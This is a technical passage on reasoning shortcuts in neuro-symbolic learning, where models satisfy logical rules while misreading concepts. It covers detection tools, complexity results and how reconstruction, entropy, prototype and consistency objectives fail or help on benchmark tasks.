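An obvious way to look for shortcuts by hand is to swap two concept values and check whether all the training labels are still correct. Takemura and colleagues examined how well this works. They treat the task as a constraint satisfaction problem, which is a search for values that meet a list of conditions. Each class of images, such as all pictures of a 3, is a variable, and its value is what the model reads it as. The conditions are the training facts and, in most of the paper, a requirement that the readings be one-to-one.

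Their first example has the digits 0 to 3 and two facts: the images of 0 and 3 add up to 3, and so do the images of 1 and 2. The pairs of values that sum to 3 are 0 with 3 and 1 with 2. There are two ways to match these pairs to the pairs of images and two ways to order each pair, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 one-to-one groundings satisfy both facts. A swap test would detect this ambiguity, because exchanging 1 and 2 still satisfies both facts.

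Here the facts fall into two separate groups, one about the images of 0 and 3 and one about the images of 1 and 2. It is tempting to conclude that the groundings would be unique if the facts linked all the images together. The second example in the same paper shows otherwise. It has the digits 0 to 2 and uses counting modulo 3, so that 0 follows 2. The facts are that the image of 1 comes right after the image of 0, and the image of 2 right after the image of 1. These facts connect all three images, but three readings satisfy them:

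| Reading | Image of 0 | Image of 1 | Image of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Rotated by one | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Rotated by two | 2 | 0 | 1 |

No swap turns one of these readings into another, because a swap leaves one of the three values in place, while a rotation moves all three. Takemura and colleagues prove that a task with a unique grounding always passes the swap test, but this example shows that a task can pass the test and still have more than one grounding.

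The test misses the shift by 5 in the same way. The shift consists of five simultaneous swaps, 0 with 5, 1 with 6 and so on, and none of them works alone. If the network swapped only 0 and 5, it would read 0 + 1 as 5 + 1. A shared network has to treat a digit the same way wherever it appears, so some rearrangements are possible only all at once. An extractor that can be any function can freely permute the combinations behind each label, and a sequence of single swaps can produce any such permutation.

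Conversely, facts that fall into separate groups can still determine how every image is read. Another benchmark task uses the digits 0 to 4 and the sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two sums fix the readings of 0 and 1. A one-to-one reading then has only the values 2, 3 and 4 left for the other three images. The readings of the images of 2 and 3 must add up to 5, so the image of 2 reads as either 2 or 3. If it read as 3, the image of 4 would also have to read as 3 to make 6, and the reading would no longer be one-to-one, so only the correct reading remains.

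Takemura and colleagues point out that a task can have several groundings even when its whole symmetry group, rotations included, contains only the identity, so computing that group cannot establish that the task is safe either. Suppose the counting example keeps its three digits and the one-to-one requirement, but uses ordinary counting, where nothing follows 2, and keeps only the first fact, that the image of 1 comes right after the image of 0. Two groundings fit: the correct one, (0, 1, 2), and the rotated one, (1, 2, 0). Rotating the correct grounding gives the second, but rotating the second gives (2, 0, 1), which would require 0 to come right after 2. The rotation is therefore not a symmetry, and neither is any other relabelling except the identity.

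This cannot happen with complete data, where every one-to-one grounding that fits is a symmetry of the rule. With incomplete data, applying two valid groundings in succession can fail, because the first may turn a combination seen in training into an unseen one, whose label the second may then change. In the last example, the rotation turns the pair (0, 1) from the training data into (1, 2), which is missing from it.

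No one has yet found a simple property of the facts that guarantees a unique grounding. Takemura and colleagues suspect that uniqueness depends on some combination of how well the facts connect the images and how tightly each fact restricts the values, but they leave the question open. For now, the reliable way to check whether a grounding is unique is to search for alternatives.

### Checking a task before training

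The search needs only the rule and a list of the concept combinations that occur in training, so it can run without images or a trained model. It is difficult because there are so many candidate maps. With k yes-or-no concepts there are 2ᵏ combinations, and an unrestricted extractor can map each one to any of the 2ᵏ. For the 21 concepts in the driving data, the number of possible maps has more than 13 million digits.

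Bortolotti and colleagues built a tool called countrss that avoids listing the maps one by one. It describes a grounding by a grid of zeros and ones, in which a 1 means that the model reads a certain true value as a certain learned value. It then writes a logical formula with three kinds of conditions:

- Each true value has exactly one reading.
- Each concept keeps to its own source, so that a learned concept cannot draw on an arbitrary mixture of true ones.
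- The rule gives the correct label for every combination in the training data.

Every solution of the formula is a grounding that fits. Counting these solutions is a standard problem called model counting, and efficient programs exist for it. For larger tasks, the tool uses a program whose estimate has a known probability of being close to the true number. The tool depends on the second condition, because without it the formulas would be far too large for current solvers.

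Bortolotti and colleagues tried the tool on two rules for three bits. With complete data, it found 6 groundings for "all three bits are 1" and 24 for parity. The tool does not fix which learned bit corresponds to which true bit, so there are 3! = 6 ways to match them. These are the only groundings the first rule allows. Parity also allows the 2² = 4 combinations of flips from the modular formula for each matching, which gives 6 × 4 = 24.

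They also ran it with a single training example. A learned bit can copy its true bit, reverse it, always be 0 or always be 1, so there are 6 × 4³ = 384 candidates before any data. One example of parity rules out half of them and leaves 192. For the other rule, a rare label can be much more informative than a common one. An example with all three bits equal to 1 leaves only 48 candidates, because the model must read all three correctly, while an example with the opposite label leaves 336.

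Takemura and colleagues used answer set programming, a method in which the programmer describes what counts as a solution and a solver finds all the solutions. Their program declares the classes of images and the possible values, generates every assignment of values to images, and discards the intended reading and any assignment that violates a training fact. If nothing is left, the task has no shortcuts. Otherwise the solver lists them. The programmer can include or omit a single line to require one-to-one readings or allow collapses. The program complements countrss, which estimates how many shortcuts there are, because it can stop as soon as it finds one.

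Neither approach can be fast on every task unless widely held beliefs about computation are wrong. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a task has a unique one-to-one grounding is coNP-complete. A second grounding is easy to check once found, but confirming that none exists may require ruling out an enormous number of candidates. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, so it is as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. They also prove that finding the set of corrections that takes the least effort is NP-hard.

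The proof of the first two results turns any logical formula into a grounding task. Each variable of the formula gets two image classes and two values. Reading the pair the intended way represents "true", and exchanging the two values represents "false", so every permitted grounding represents one assignment of truth values. The constraints accept the intended grounding unconditionally and accept any other only if its assignment satisfies the formula. The intended grounding makes every variable true, and this assignment would go uncounted if it satisfied the formula, so the proof adds a variable that must be false. The shortcuts then correspond exactly to the solutions of the formula, so a program that could always decide or count shortcuts quickly could do the same for the solutions of any formula.

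These are worst-case results. Constraints that make an exception for the intended grounding look nothing like traffic laws or arithmetic. For some rules, such as modular addition, a formula gives the answer.

### Shortcut counts for eight benchmark tasks

Takemura and colleagues ran their program on eight tasks from the benchmark suite by Bortolotti and colleagues. The table counts only shortcuts, so it excludes the intended grounding. The solver stopped at 10,000 solutions.

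| Task | Classes or concepts to read | All shortcuts | One-to-one shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or of two bits | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Addition with digits 0 to 4, four sums | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Addition with even or odd pairs | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| Systems of equations with digits | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Matching objects in rendered 3D scenes (CLE4EVR) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| Patterns of coloured shapes (Kandinsky) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
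| Driving, real dashcam images (BDD-OIA) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |
| Driving, synthetic images (SDD-OIA) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

Each run took about half a second or less. In the arithmetic tasks, almost all the shortcuts are collapses. Requiring a one-to-one reading removes every shortcut in two of these tasks and 34 of the 35 in the task with even and odd digits. It doesn't remove the only shortcut for exclusive-or, which flips both bits and so is already one-to-one.

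In the other four tasks, thousands of shortcuts still meet the requirement. For the 3D scenes, 5,760 one-to-one readings fit the constraints, including the intended one. Eight items can be matched to eight concepts in 40,320 ways, so the constraints leave one in seven.

The counts for these four tasks may not hold for the full datasets, because Takemura and colleagues computed them from two to eight artificial examples per task, chosen to cover different parts of the rule. The real driving dataset has 16,082 training images. More examples can only remove groundings, so a zero in the table would also hold for the full data, but a large number might shrink. They also reduced the coloured-shapes task from 18 concepts to 8 to keep the search manageable, so the full version could have more shortcuts than the table shows. The counts for the two driving tasks therefore show that a handful of examples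 leaves many groundings possible, but not how many shortcuts the complete datasets allow.

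## Reconstruction objectives

A collapse loses information about the input. Developers can penalise this by jointly training the extractor and a decoder that redraws the input from the concepts. If the extractor reads both 2 and 5 as 4, the decoder receives a 4 either way and will sometimes draw the wrong digit. However, a one-to-one relabelling loses no information, so the decoder can learn to redraw the input equally well from relabelled or correct concepts.

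### What perfect reconstruction rules out

Concepts alone do not determine a picture, because two people may write a 3 with a different slant and thickness. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato and colleagues therefore gave the extractor a second output, z, for the style of the input. The reconstruction loss is

$$R(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c \mid x),\; z \sim p(z \mid x)}\big[\log p_\varphi(x \mid c, z)\big],$$

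where φ stands for the decoder's parameters. The loss is low if the decoder, given the extracted concepts and style, assigns a high probability to the original picture.

The guarantee against collapse assumes that content and style stay apart: c depends only on the true concepts g, and z only on the true style. The loss then splits into a part for the style and a part for the concepts. For a remapping α, the concept part is

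$$\mathbb{E}_{g}\big[-\log p_\varphi(g \mid \alpha(g))\big],$$

where the probability is the decoder's chance of drawing the true combination g when it receives α(g). Suppose α maps two different combinations, g and g′, to the same c. The decoder's probabilities for g and g′ given c add up to at most 1, so they cannot both equal 1, and at least one of the two combinations has a positive loss. The concept part can therefore reach zero only if α is one-to-one on the combinations that occur in training.

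The same formula gives the reconstruction loss from a collapse. If two merged combinations are equally common, the best decoder gives each a probability of one half, so the loss is one bit whenever either occurs. In the driving example, one shortcut maps three of the four scenes to "red light only". If the four scenes are equally common, the loss is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, in each of those three scenes, and averages about 1.19 bits over all four. The shortcut that swaps pedestrians and red lights has no reconstruction loss.

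Keeping combinations of concept values apart is a weaker requirement than keeping the values of each concept apart. In the task with even and odd digits, only two of the 36 groundings are one-to-one on the digits, but four keep all 16 training pairs apart. One of these four reads both 3 and 5 as 4. It reads 1 + 5 as 2 + 4, 3 + 7 as 4 + 6 and 3 + 9 as 4 + 8, so a decoder that receives both digits can tell from the other digit whether the 4 stands for 3 or 5. A decoder that draws each digit only from its own reading cannot do this, so accurate reconstruction then requires the digits themselves to be kept apart. Complete data have the same effect for a factorised extractor, since every digit then occurs with every other.

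### How the decoder absorbs a relabelling

Let σ be a symmetry of the rule. As before, the relabelled extractor gives σ(c) the probability that the original gave c, and it leaves the style output alone. Now build a decoder that first undoes σ and then draws as the old one did:

$$p_{\varphi'}(x \mid c, z) = p_\varphi(x \mid \sigma^{-1}(c), z).$$

The reconstruction loss of the relabelled pair is

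$$R_\sigma(x) = -\sum_{c} p(\sigma^{-1}(c) \mid x)\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log p_\varphi(x \mid \sigma^{-1}(c), z)\big].$$

Substituting c′ = σ⁻¹(c) turns this into the original loss with its terms reordered, so the two losses are equal. The label losses are also equal, by the earlier proof, so the whole objective is unchanged. This holds even if the decoder is imperfect, since if the original drawings are blurred, the relabelled pair produces the same blurred drawings.

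The argument about the drawings works for any one-to-one relabelling σ of the combinations. Only the label loss requires σ to be a symmetry of the rule. Reconstruction therefore cannot help to choose among one-to-one groundings, and only the rule can exclude any of them.

The table shows how three models process a picture of a handwritten 0 followed by a slanted 1 when the rule is exclusive-or. The third model reads both (0, 1) and (1, 0) as (0, 1), and its reconstruction loss is calculated on the assumption that these two pairs are equally common.

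| Step | Correct reading | Both bits flipped | Two pairs merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor's output | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Rule's answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Decoder's drawing | 0, then slanted 1 | 0, then slanted 1 | either order |
| Lowest possible concept cost | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The decoder with flipped inputs is no more complex than the original. Suppose the original decoder sets the darkness of some pixel to 0.2 + 0.6b, where b is the bit. If the extractor outputs r = 1 − b instead, a decoder that computes 0.8 − 0.6r gives the same darkness. The new sign and constant are no harder to learn than the original ones.

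### The three-bit parity experiment

Marconato and colleagues also tried reconstruction in their 2023 three-bit parity test, which used a DeepProbLog model. One network encoded the true bits into concepts, and another decoded the concepts back into bits, with no images or style variables. Perfect reconstruction leaves 576 of the 65,536 optimal groundings, and 575 of those are wrong.

They trained the model with and without the reconstruction term and published a confusion matrix for each version. Each matrix has a row for each true combination and a column for each learned one. A one-to-one grounding fills one cell in each row and column, and it is correct only if all of those cells lie on the diagonal.

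Both models satisfied the rule but had learned shortcuts. The second also reconstructed its input, so it must have distinguished all eight combinations but mislabeled at least some of them. These two examples show that the failure can happen, but not how often. The roles of the three output units can be arranged in six ways, and by symmetry, ordinary random starting weights make all six versions of the correct reading equally likely. A run therefore has at most a one in six chance of ending at the correct reading, with or without the decoder.

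### Decoders that break the tie

The proof's third premise is that the decoder can adapt to the new names. Three kinds of decoder violate this premise, each for a different reason.

A decoder fixed in advance cannot adjust to the relabelling. Suppose the decoder is a graphics program that draws a 0 for the value 0 and a 1 for the value 1. If the extractor flips the bits, a picture of "0, 1" is reconstructed as "1, 0", and the reconstruction loss is large. This selects the correct grounding, but only because the program supplies much the same information as a labelled picture of each digit. Freezing a decoder learned in an earlier run without concept labels would make the names consistent from run to run but not necessarily correct, because that decoder may have learned to draw from flipped bits.

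An image generator conditioned on concept names violates the premise because its loss depends on the names. If the extractor outputs "pedestrian", the generator draws a person because it was trained on captioned images. The captions take the place of concept labels, but Marconato and colleagues warn in their overview that pretrained models can fail to identify even basic visual concepts. The generator also has to stay fixed. If training can adjust the vectors that represent "pedestrian" and "red light", it can swap them, which makes the names arbitrary.

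Some decoders can adjust to certain relabellings but are too weak to undo them all. For three-bit parity, consider a decoder that computes each true bit as a weighted sum of the learned bits plus a constant. For such a sum to equal zero or one on all eight combinations, it must copy a single bit, reverse one or stay constant. The decoder can therefore undo only 24 of the 576 one-to-one groundings, those that reorder the bits and flip either none or two of them. It excludes the other 552, but 23 of the remaining 24 are wrong.

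A limited decoder may even favour the wrong names, because training then favours readings that the decoder can easily draw from. Suppose a simple decoder draws each bit's picture as in the pixel example, and training also penalises large constants. The constant in each pixel is its darkness when the reported bit is 0. A handwritten 1 usually takes less ink than a 0, so the penalty is smaller when the model reports 1s as 0s, which breaks the tie in favour of the wrong names.

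### When the style variables carry the content

Even the guarantee against collapse depends on keeping content out of z, which the reconstruction loss does not enforce. If z contains a compressed copy of the whole picture, the decoder can ignore the concepts and still reconstruct the picture perfectly. The extractor can then read every digit as 0, in a task that allows it, without raising the reconstruction loss.

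Leakage can also give a concept a meaning unrelated to the digits. In exclusive-or, suppose the two bits differ. The extractor could report (0, 1) when the handwriting is slanted and (1, 0) when it is upright, while z records which of the two digits is the 1. The label is correct and the picture is fully recoverable, but the order of the reported bits now represents slant.

Making z smaller has limited benefit, because z must have room for slant, thickness and everything else that varies, and even a single real number can encode which of ten digits is in the picture. In the digit experiments by Marconato and colleagues, the decoder received 40 numbers for each pair, although two digits with ten possible values each require only 20. Leakage and difficulties in optimisation may both contribute to the poor results of reconstruction in practice. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the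 Right Reasons*, found that models with a reconstruction term still used only about three of the ten digit values on the even and odd digit task.

Photographs make the problem harder. A decoder for dashcam images has to reproduce road, sky and buildings, none of which the driving concepts describe, so z has to encode most of the scene. A red light may occupy only a few dozen pixels, so drawing it wrongly may add little to the total loss. Marconato and colleagues note that redrawing a pedestrian requires separating the person from the background, which may take bounding boxes or segmentation masks. They consider reconstruction impractical for such complex real-world inputs.

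### Prototypes and generative models

Prototype methods separate concept values without reconstructing the image. A network maps each image to a point in a space, and each concept value has a reference point in that space, called a prototype. The closer the image's point is to a prototype, the more probable that value is. If training could move the prototypes freely and used no concept labels, swapping the prototypes of 3 and 8 would swap the readings and change nothing else, so the third premise would hold.

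Andolfi and Giunchiglia avoid this by computing each prototype from labelled images. In their theory, they first assume that all images with the same concept value land nearest to the same prototype, and that different values go to different prototypes. Under this assumption, the clusters can be perfect while all the names are wrong, as with perfect reconstruction. The labelled images then supply the names. If a labelled 3 defines the prototype "3" and all 3s cluster together, the other 3s get the right name too.

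With one labelled image per concept value, DeepProbLog's concept F1 score rose from 4 to 96 out of 100 on the even and odd digits, and from 25 to 94 on patterns of coloured shapes. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia withheld the labels for some shapes and colours, the score on the patterns fell to 65 with one value unlabelled and to 42 with two. A drop is expected if the model needs labels to name its clusters, but fewer labels may also produce worse clusters, so the drop does not measure the naming problem alone.

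A more recent method, from *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti et al., 2026), searches through concept combinations that satisfy the rule and uses prototypes to decide which of them match the picture. In one of the paper's tasks, the model sees a 4 × 4 Sudoku board of handwritten digits and must say whether it is valid. Validity depends only on which cells contain the same digit, so all 4! = 24 ways of renaming the four digits preserve it. A random renaming leaves one of the four digits correct on average.

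A search without prototypes classified 76% of boards correctly but only 32% of digits, close to the 25% expected from random names. With one labelled example per digit, the new method reached 90% on boards and 99% on digits. A model that had only renamed the digits would have classified all the boards correctly, so the comparison is not a clean test of relabelling.

In the same paper, when Galván-López and colleagues removed the prototype anchor from their method, digit accuracy fell only to 90%, averaged over ten runs, although board accuracy dropped to 60%. Without any information about names, ten runs would almost never all settle on the right one of 24 namings. This version probably still learned from the labelled digits, since the full training objective includes a separate loss for classifying them, which would make the result consistent with the symmetry argument.

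Generative neuro-symbolic models infer concepts from inputs and also generate inputs from concepts, so they already include a decoder. Marconato and colleagues expect shortcuts to affect these models too, except where reconstruction happens to prevent them, but the theory does not yet formally cover such models. The decoder argument applies directly if the model learns its generator and its concepts together without concept labels. The generator can then learn to draw a pedestrian whenever it receives "red light", and its pictures will look no different.

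## Entropy and consistency objectives

Developers can also discourage collapse without a decoder. An entropy term rewards the extractor for using all the concept values. A consistency term rewards readings that agree with the rule, with each other, or with the readings of another model. These terms need less computation than reconstruction, but most of them give a relabelled extractor the same score as the original. One common entropy term scores some relabellings differently, but it can favour the wrong one.

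### Three kinds of entropy

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads probability over its possible values. It is zero if one value has all the probability and highest if all values are equally probable. Existing entropy terms apply this measure to different distributions.

Joint entropy concerns whole combinations of concepts. Averaging the extractor's output over all inputs gives the share of each combination in the model's reports, p̄(c) = 𝔼ₓ[p(c | x)], and the joint entropy is

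$$H_{\text{joint}} = -\sum_{c} \bar p(c)\,\log_2 \bar p(c).$$

Per-concept entropy treats each concept separately. Let p̄ᵢ be the average prediction for concept i, which has mᵢ possible values. For their 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues added the loss

$$1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{H(\bar p_i)}{\log_2 m_i},$$

where k is the number of concepts. This loss is zero only if the model reports every value of every concept equally often. Marconato and colleagues point out that such an even spread may conflict with the task.

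Smoothing discourages confidence in single predictions, for instance by rewarding a high entropy of p(c | x) for each input x. *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (2017) traces the idea, which predates work on shortcuts, to reinforcement learning, where researchers encouraged varied outputs to improve exploration. The same paper describes a closely related method, label smoothing, which trains a classifier on targets shifted slightly toward the uniform distribution.

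In practice, developers compute the averages over a small batch of inputs, which makes these terms less distinct. With a batch of one input, per-concept entropy becomes smoothing. In the three-image addition task from *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, a batch contained two examples, or six images. Six confident readings cover at most six of the ten digits, so even a network that read every image correctly and confidently could reach an entropy of only log₁₀ 6, or about 0.78, out of a maximum of 1. The term therefore also penalised correct, confident readings. The experimenters considered it necessary only at the start of training and noted that it can be dropped later.

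### What relabelling does to the entropy

A relabelled extractor predicts σ(c) as often as the original predicted c, so the joint entropy sums the same terms in a different order and does not change. This holds for every one-to-one relabelling, including those that break the rule. Relabelling also leaves smoothing of whole combinations unchanged, because it only reorders the probabilities for each input.

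Fewer relabellings preserve the average per-concept entropy. Flipping a bit preserves it because a frequency of 0.7 becomes 0.3, which has the same entropy, and exchanging two concepts only swaps two terms of the average. But some symmetries rearrange whole combinations of concept values, which can change how often each concept is on and so change the average.

Suppose the rule is the parity of three bits, and the bits are independent and each equal to 1 with probability 0.7. The combinations 000 and 011 have the same parity, so exchanging them and leaving the other six alone is a symmetry. The true combination 000 occurs with probability 0.3³ = 0.027, and 011 with probability 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.147. After the exchange, the model reports the second bit as 1 with frequency

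$$0.7 - 0.147 + 0.027 = 0.58,$$

and the same goes for the third bit. A frequency of 0.58 is closer to one half than 0.70 is, so the entropy of these two concepts rises from 0.88 to 0.98 bits. The exchanged reading is wrong on 17.4% of inputs and gets a better entropy score than the correct one.

| Reading | Frequency of 1 for each concept | Mean per-concept entropy (bits) | Joint entropy (bits) |
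|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.88 | 2.64 |
| First two concepts flipped | 0.30, 0.30, 0.70 | 0.88 | 2.64 |
| 000 and 011 exchanged | 0.70, 0.58, 0.58 | 0.95 | 2.64 |
| Even spread over the four combinations with the right parity | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

The example is typical of this task. Of the 576 one-to-one groundings that preserve parity, 432 have a mean per-concept entropy of 0.95 bits, and the other 144, including the correct one, have 0.88 bits. No one-to-one grounding scores worse than the correct one.

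The last row of the table describes a model that recognises only the parity. It has the highest score on both kinds of entropy, so maximising entropy can reward a loss of information. An extractor that outputs independent probabilities for the three bits cannot spread its prediction for a single image over just the four combinations with the right parity, but it can get the same averages by choosing among them according to something irrelevant, such as the slant of the handwriting.

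The same effect occurs with the driving rule. Suppose 10% of scenes contain a pedestrian and, independently, 30% contain a red light. A model could swap "red light only" with "pedestrian and red light", since the car must stop in both cases. It would then report pedestrians in 34% of scenes, and the entropy of the pedestrian concept would rise from 0.47 to 0.92 bits. Maximising entropy thus favours a model that reports a pedestrian at every red light where there is none.

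These cases need an extractor that processes the whole input. A factorised extractor can only rename the values within each concept, which leaves per-concept entropy unchanged. For such an extractor, the entropy term can discourage collapse but does not favour the correct reading over its relabelled versions.

Smoothing can encourage collapse. Suppose the extractor predicts pedestrians and red lights independently, and smoothing keeps every probability between 0.1 and 0.9. In a scene with only a red light, the most confident correct prediction gives "stop" a probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.91. A model that predicts both a pedestrian and a red light gives "stop" a probability of 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. A model that predicts both whenever the car must stop therefore has a lower label loss.

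In their overview, Marconato and colleagues raise the separate objection that smoothing prevents a model from committing fully to one wrong reading but permits hedged shortcuts, which divide the probability among combinations with the same label. The overview also notes that no formal result shows that maximising entropy reduces the number of shortcuts.

### Matching a known frequency

When developers know roughly how often a concept occurs, they can penalise the distance between the model's frequency and the known one, instead of pushing every frequency toward one half. If a bit is 1 in 70% of inputs, a model that flips it outputs 1 for only 30% and is penalised. The penalty cannot detect the flip if the bit is 1 in half of the inputs, because flipping it leaves the frequency unchanged.

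The method also needs many more inputs when the frequency is near one half. Telling 0.7 from 0.3 with an error rate of a few percent takes about 20 inputs, while telling 0.51 from 0.49 equally well takes about 10,000. In the second case, the known figure must also be accurate to within a percentage point for the particular data being used. For example, a developer whose cameras filmed mostly motorways could not rely on a pedestrian count from a city centre.

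Several groundings can remain possible even when the exact frequency of each concept is known. In the parity example, 36 of the 576 one-to-one groundings give all three concepts a frequency of 0.7. Knowing the frequency of every combination would not narrow these down, because 011, 101 and 110 are equally common, as are 001, 010 and 100, and a model can permute the combinations within each trio freely. If the three bits had frequencies of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, no two combinations with the same parity would be equally common, and the full table of frequencies would single out the correct grounding.

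Digit frequencies do not help in the task with even and odd digits either. If the 16 training pairs are equally common, 0, 2, 5 and 7 each make up one sixteenth of the digits and the other six make up one eighth each. The shortcut that adds 5 to every digit modulo 10 swaps only equally common digits, so all ten frequencies stay the same.

When frequency matching works, it is because the frequency is tied to a named concept. Someone has to supply that frequency from outside statistics or a labelled sample. With a labelled sample, the developers could train on the labels directly.

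### Consistency with the rule

Many systems do not build the rule into the model's predictions. They penalise the network for concepts that break the rule, and one widely used penalty is the semantic loss:

$$-\log \sum_{c:\,\beta(c)=y} p(c \mid x).$$

The sum is the probability that DeepProbLog assigns to the correct label, which a symmetric relabelling leaves unchanged.

Logic tensor networks measure consistency with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. If "pedestrian" is true to degree a and "red light" to degree b, then "pedestrian or red light" is true to degree a + b − ab, which stays the same if a and b are exchanged. A scene read as definitely one or the other gets a degree of 1, while a = b = 0.5 gets only 0.75. Training penalizes degrees below 1, so it pushes the model toward a definite reading without affecting which of the two it adopts. Marconato and colleagues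 prove that every definite shortcut that is optimal for DeepProbLog is also optimal for the semantic loss and for logic tensor networks.

### Agreement between views and between models

Contrastive learning compares the model's readings of different pictures. Developers make two versions of an image, for example by shifting or slightly rotating it, and reward the model for reading both the same way. They also reward it for reading different images differently. The probability that two independent readings agree is

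$$A(x, x') = \sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\, p(c \mid x').$$

Relabelling the extractor reorders the terms of this sum but does not change its value. This is because a one-to-one relabelling σ satisfies σ(c) = σ(c′) exactly when c = c′, so it preserves every judgement of "same" or "different".

Marconato and colleagues compare contrastive learning to reconstruction because it discourages the model from merging images that look different. They consider it easier to train, but their overview lists no test of it on any of its four families of benchmark tasks. A contrastive term works against the correct reading if it pushes apart different images that have the same concept value. Such images make up one in ten random pairs with ten equally common digits, and half of pairs with single bits.

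They also warn that a rotation can turn one digit into another. If developers know what the change does, however, they can use it. Suppose a transformation of the image changes the true value c to τ(c), and the objective requires the model's readings to change in the same way. A relabelled model meets this requirement if

$$\sigma(\tau(c)) = \tau(\sigma(c))$$

for every value c. Turning a coin over exchanges heads and tails. A model with the names reversed also reports a change of side, so it passes. Turning a 6 upside down gives a 9. A model that adds 5 to every digit modulo 10 reads the 6 as 1 and the 9 as 4, although a 1 turned upside down is still a 1. This model fails, because the objective now contains a fact about particular digits that the shift does not preserve.

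Comparing separately trained models can reveal an ambiguity but cannot resolve it. Suppose a model learns exclusive-or with a shared digit reader, and each run ends with the correct reading or the double flip with equal probability. Five independent runs all agree with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16, so developers see a disagreement 15 times out of 16. When all five agree, they are as likely to be wrong as right. If training also rewards the models for agreeing, they converge on the same convention and developers no longer see a disagreement, but the chance of a wrong convention is still one half. The same limit applies to consistency losses on language models, which reward compatible answers to related questions.

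### When another constraint helps

A consistency term can distinguish between groundings if it enforces a relation that the relabelling breaks. All 10! = 3,628,800 ways of renaming ten digits preserve the relation "same digit", but only the identity preserves "larger than", because a one-to-one map of 0 to 9 onto itself that keeps the order must leave every digit fixed. In Takemura and colleagues' example of counting modulo 3, the rotated readings (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) satisfy both facts. Adding the fact that the third image has a larger value than the first eliminates both rotations and leaves (0, 1, 2).

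For driving, a suitable constraint is that a red light and a green light cannot both be on. A model that swaps pedestrians and red lights violates it whenever a pedestrian appears in a scene with a green light. Marconato and colleagues note that the data must contain such scenes for the constraint to help.

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) compares seven models on five versions of the addition task with the digits 0 to 4. The original version has the benchmark task's four sums, which allow two shortcuts, both collapses. The second version adds 0 + 2 = 2, which removes both shortcuts. The other three add 0 + 3 = 3, 0 + 4 = 4 or both to the second version. Since the second version already has no shortcuts, any further gain in digit accuracy would have to come from easier training.

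### Results on even and odd digits

Marconato and colleagues tested reconstruction, entropy and concept labels, alone and together, on the task with even and odd digits. They trained DeepProbLog, a network with the semantic loss, and a logic tensor network. Every model used one digit reader for both images. The semantic-loss model also had a neural layer that predicted the sum from the digit reader's outputs. The training set had 6,720 examples, and each score is an average over ten runs.

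The concept labels covered only the digits 4 and 9. In theory, these are enough, because the reading of one even digit determines the readings of all the other even digits, and the same holds for odd digits.

Maximising entropy should rule out every collapse, but it should not separate the correct reading from the shift by 5. If all 16 training pairs are equally common, the correct reading and the shift both reach 3.25 of a possible 3.32 bits. The other 34 groundings each use at most nine digit values, which limits them to log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits.

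The table gives the F1 scores out of 100, with the score for sums before the slash and the score for digits after it.

| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| Entropy | 98.1 / 0.1 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 |
| Concept labels for 4 and 9 | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
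| Reconstruction and entropy | 75.4 / 0.2 | 99.6 / 0.1 | 97.9 / 38.1 |
| Reconstruction and concept labels | 84.0 / 1.9 | 99.3 / 61.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Entropy and concept labels | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
| All three | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

No single added objective solved the problem for any system. With only the entropy objective added, DeepProbLog's score for sums rose from 85.1 to 98.1, but its score for digits stayed at 0.1. It got nearly every sum right while misreading nearly every digit. Either the shift by 5 or any of several collapses would give this result, so we cannot tell from the scores which shortcut the system learned in these runs.

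Concept labels alone also failed, although they leave only one grounding. DeepProbLog did not learn to read the labelled digits 4 and 9, and its score for sums shows that it had not reached an optimum of the rule. The weights of the added terms may have contributed, because Marconato and colleagues chose them mainly by how well the models predicted sums on validation data, as is common in the field. They gave concept labels a weight of only 0.01 in the logic tensor network because the labels interfered with the rest of training.

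Entropy and concept labels together raised the digit score to 88.0 for DeepProbLog and 98.6 for the logic tensor network. This is consistent with entropy keeping the model from merging digits and the two labelled digits determining the names. The semantic-loss model gained less, with a best digit score of 61.5. Marconato and colleagues attribute this to its separate layer, which gives it more freedom to predict the sum from badly read digits.

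The logic tensor network's digit score of 53.9 from entropy alone does not contradict the symmetry argument, even though entropy contains no information about names. First, the argument compares groundings with equal losses, and these models were no longer at an optimum of the rule, as their score for sums fell from 98.1 to 81.9. Second, the correct reading and the one shifted by 5 are tied only on the 16 training pairs. During training, the model also gives some probability to other digit pairs, and for those the shift changes the sum, for example by turning 3 + 3 into 8 + 8. The two readings therefore have the same loss at the end of training, but the earlier steps can favour either one. For exclusive-or, the symmetry covers every combination, and training from random starting weights has no such bias.

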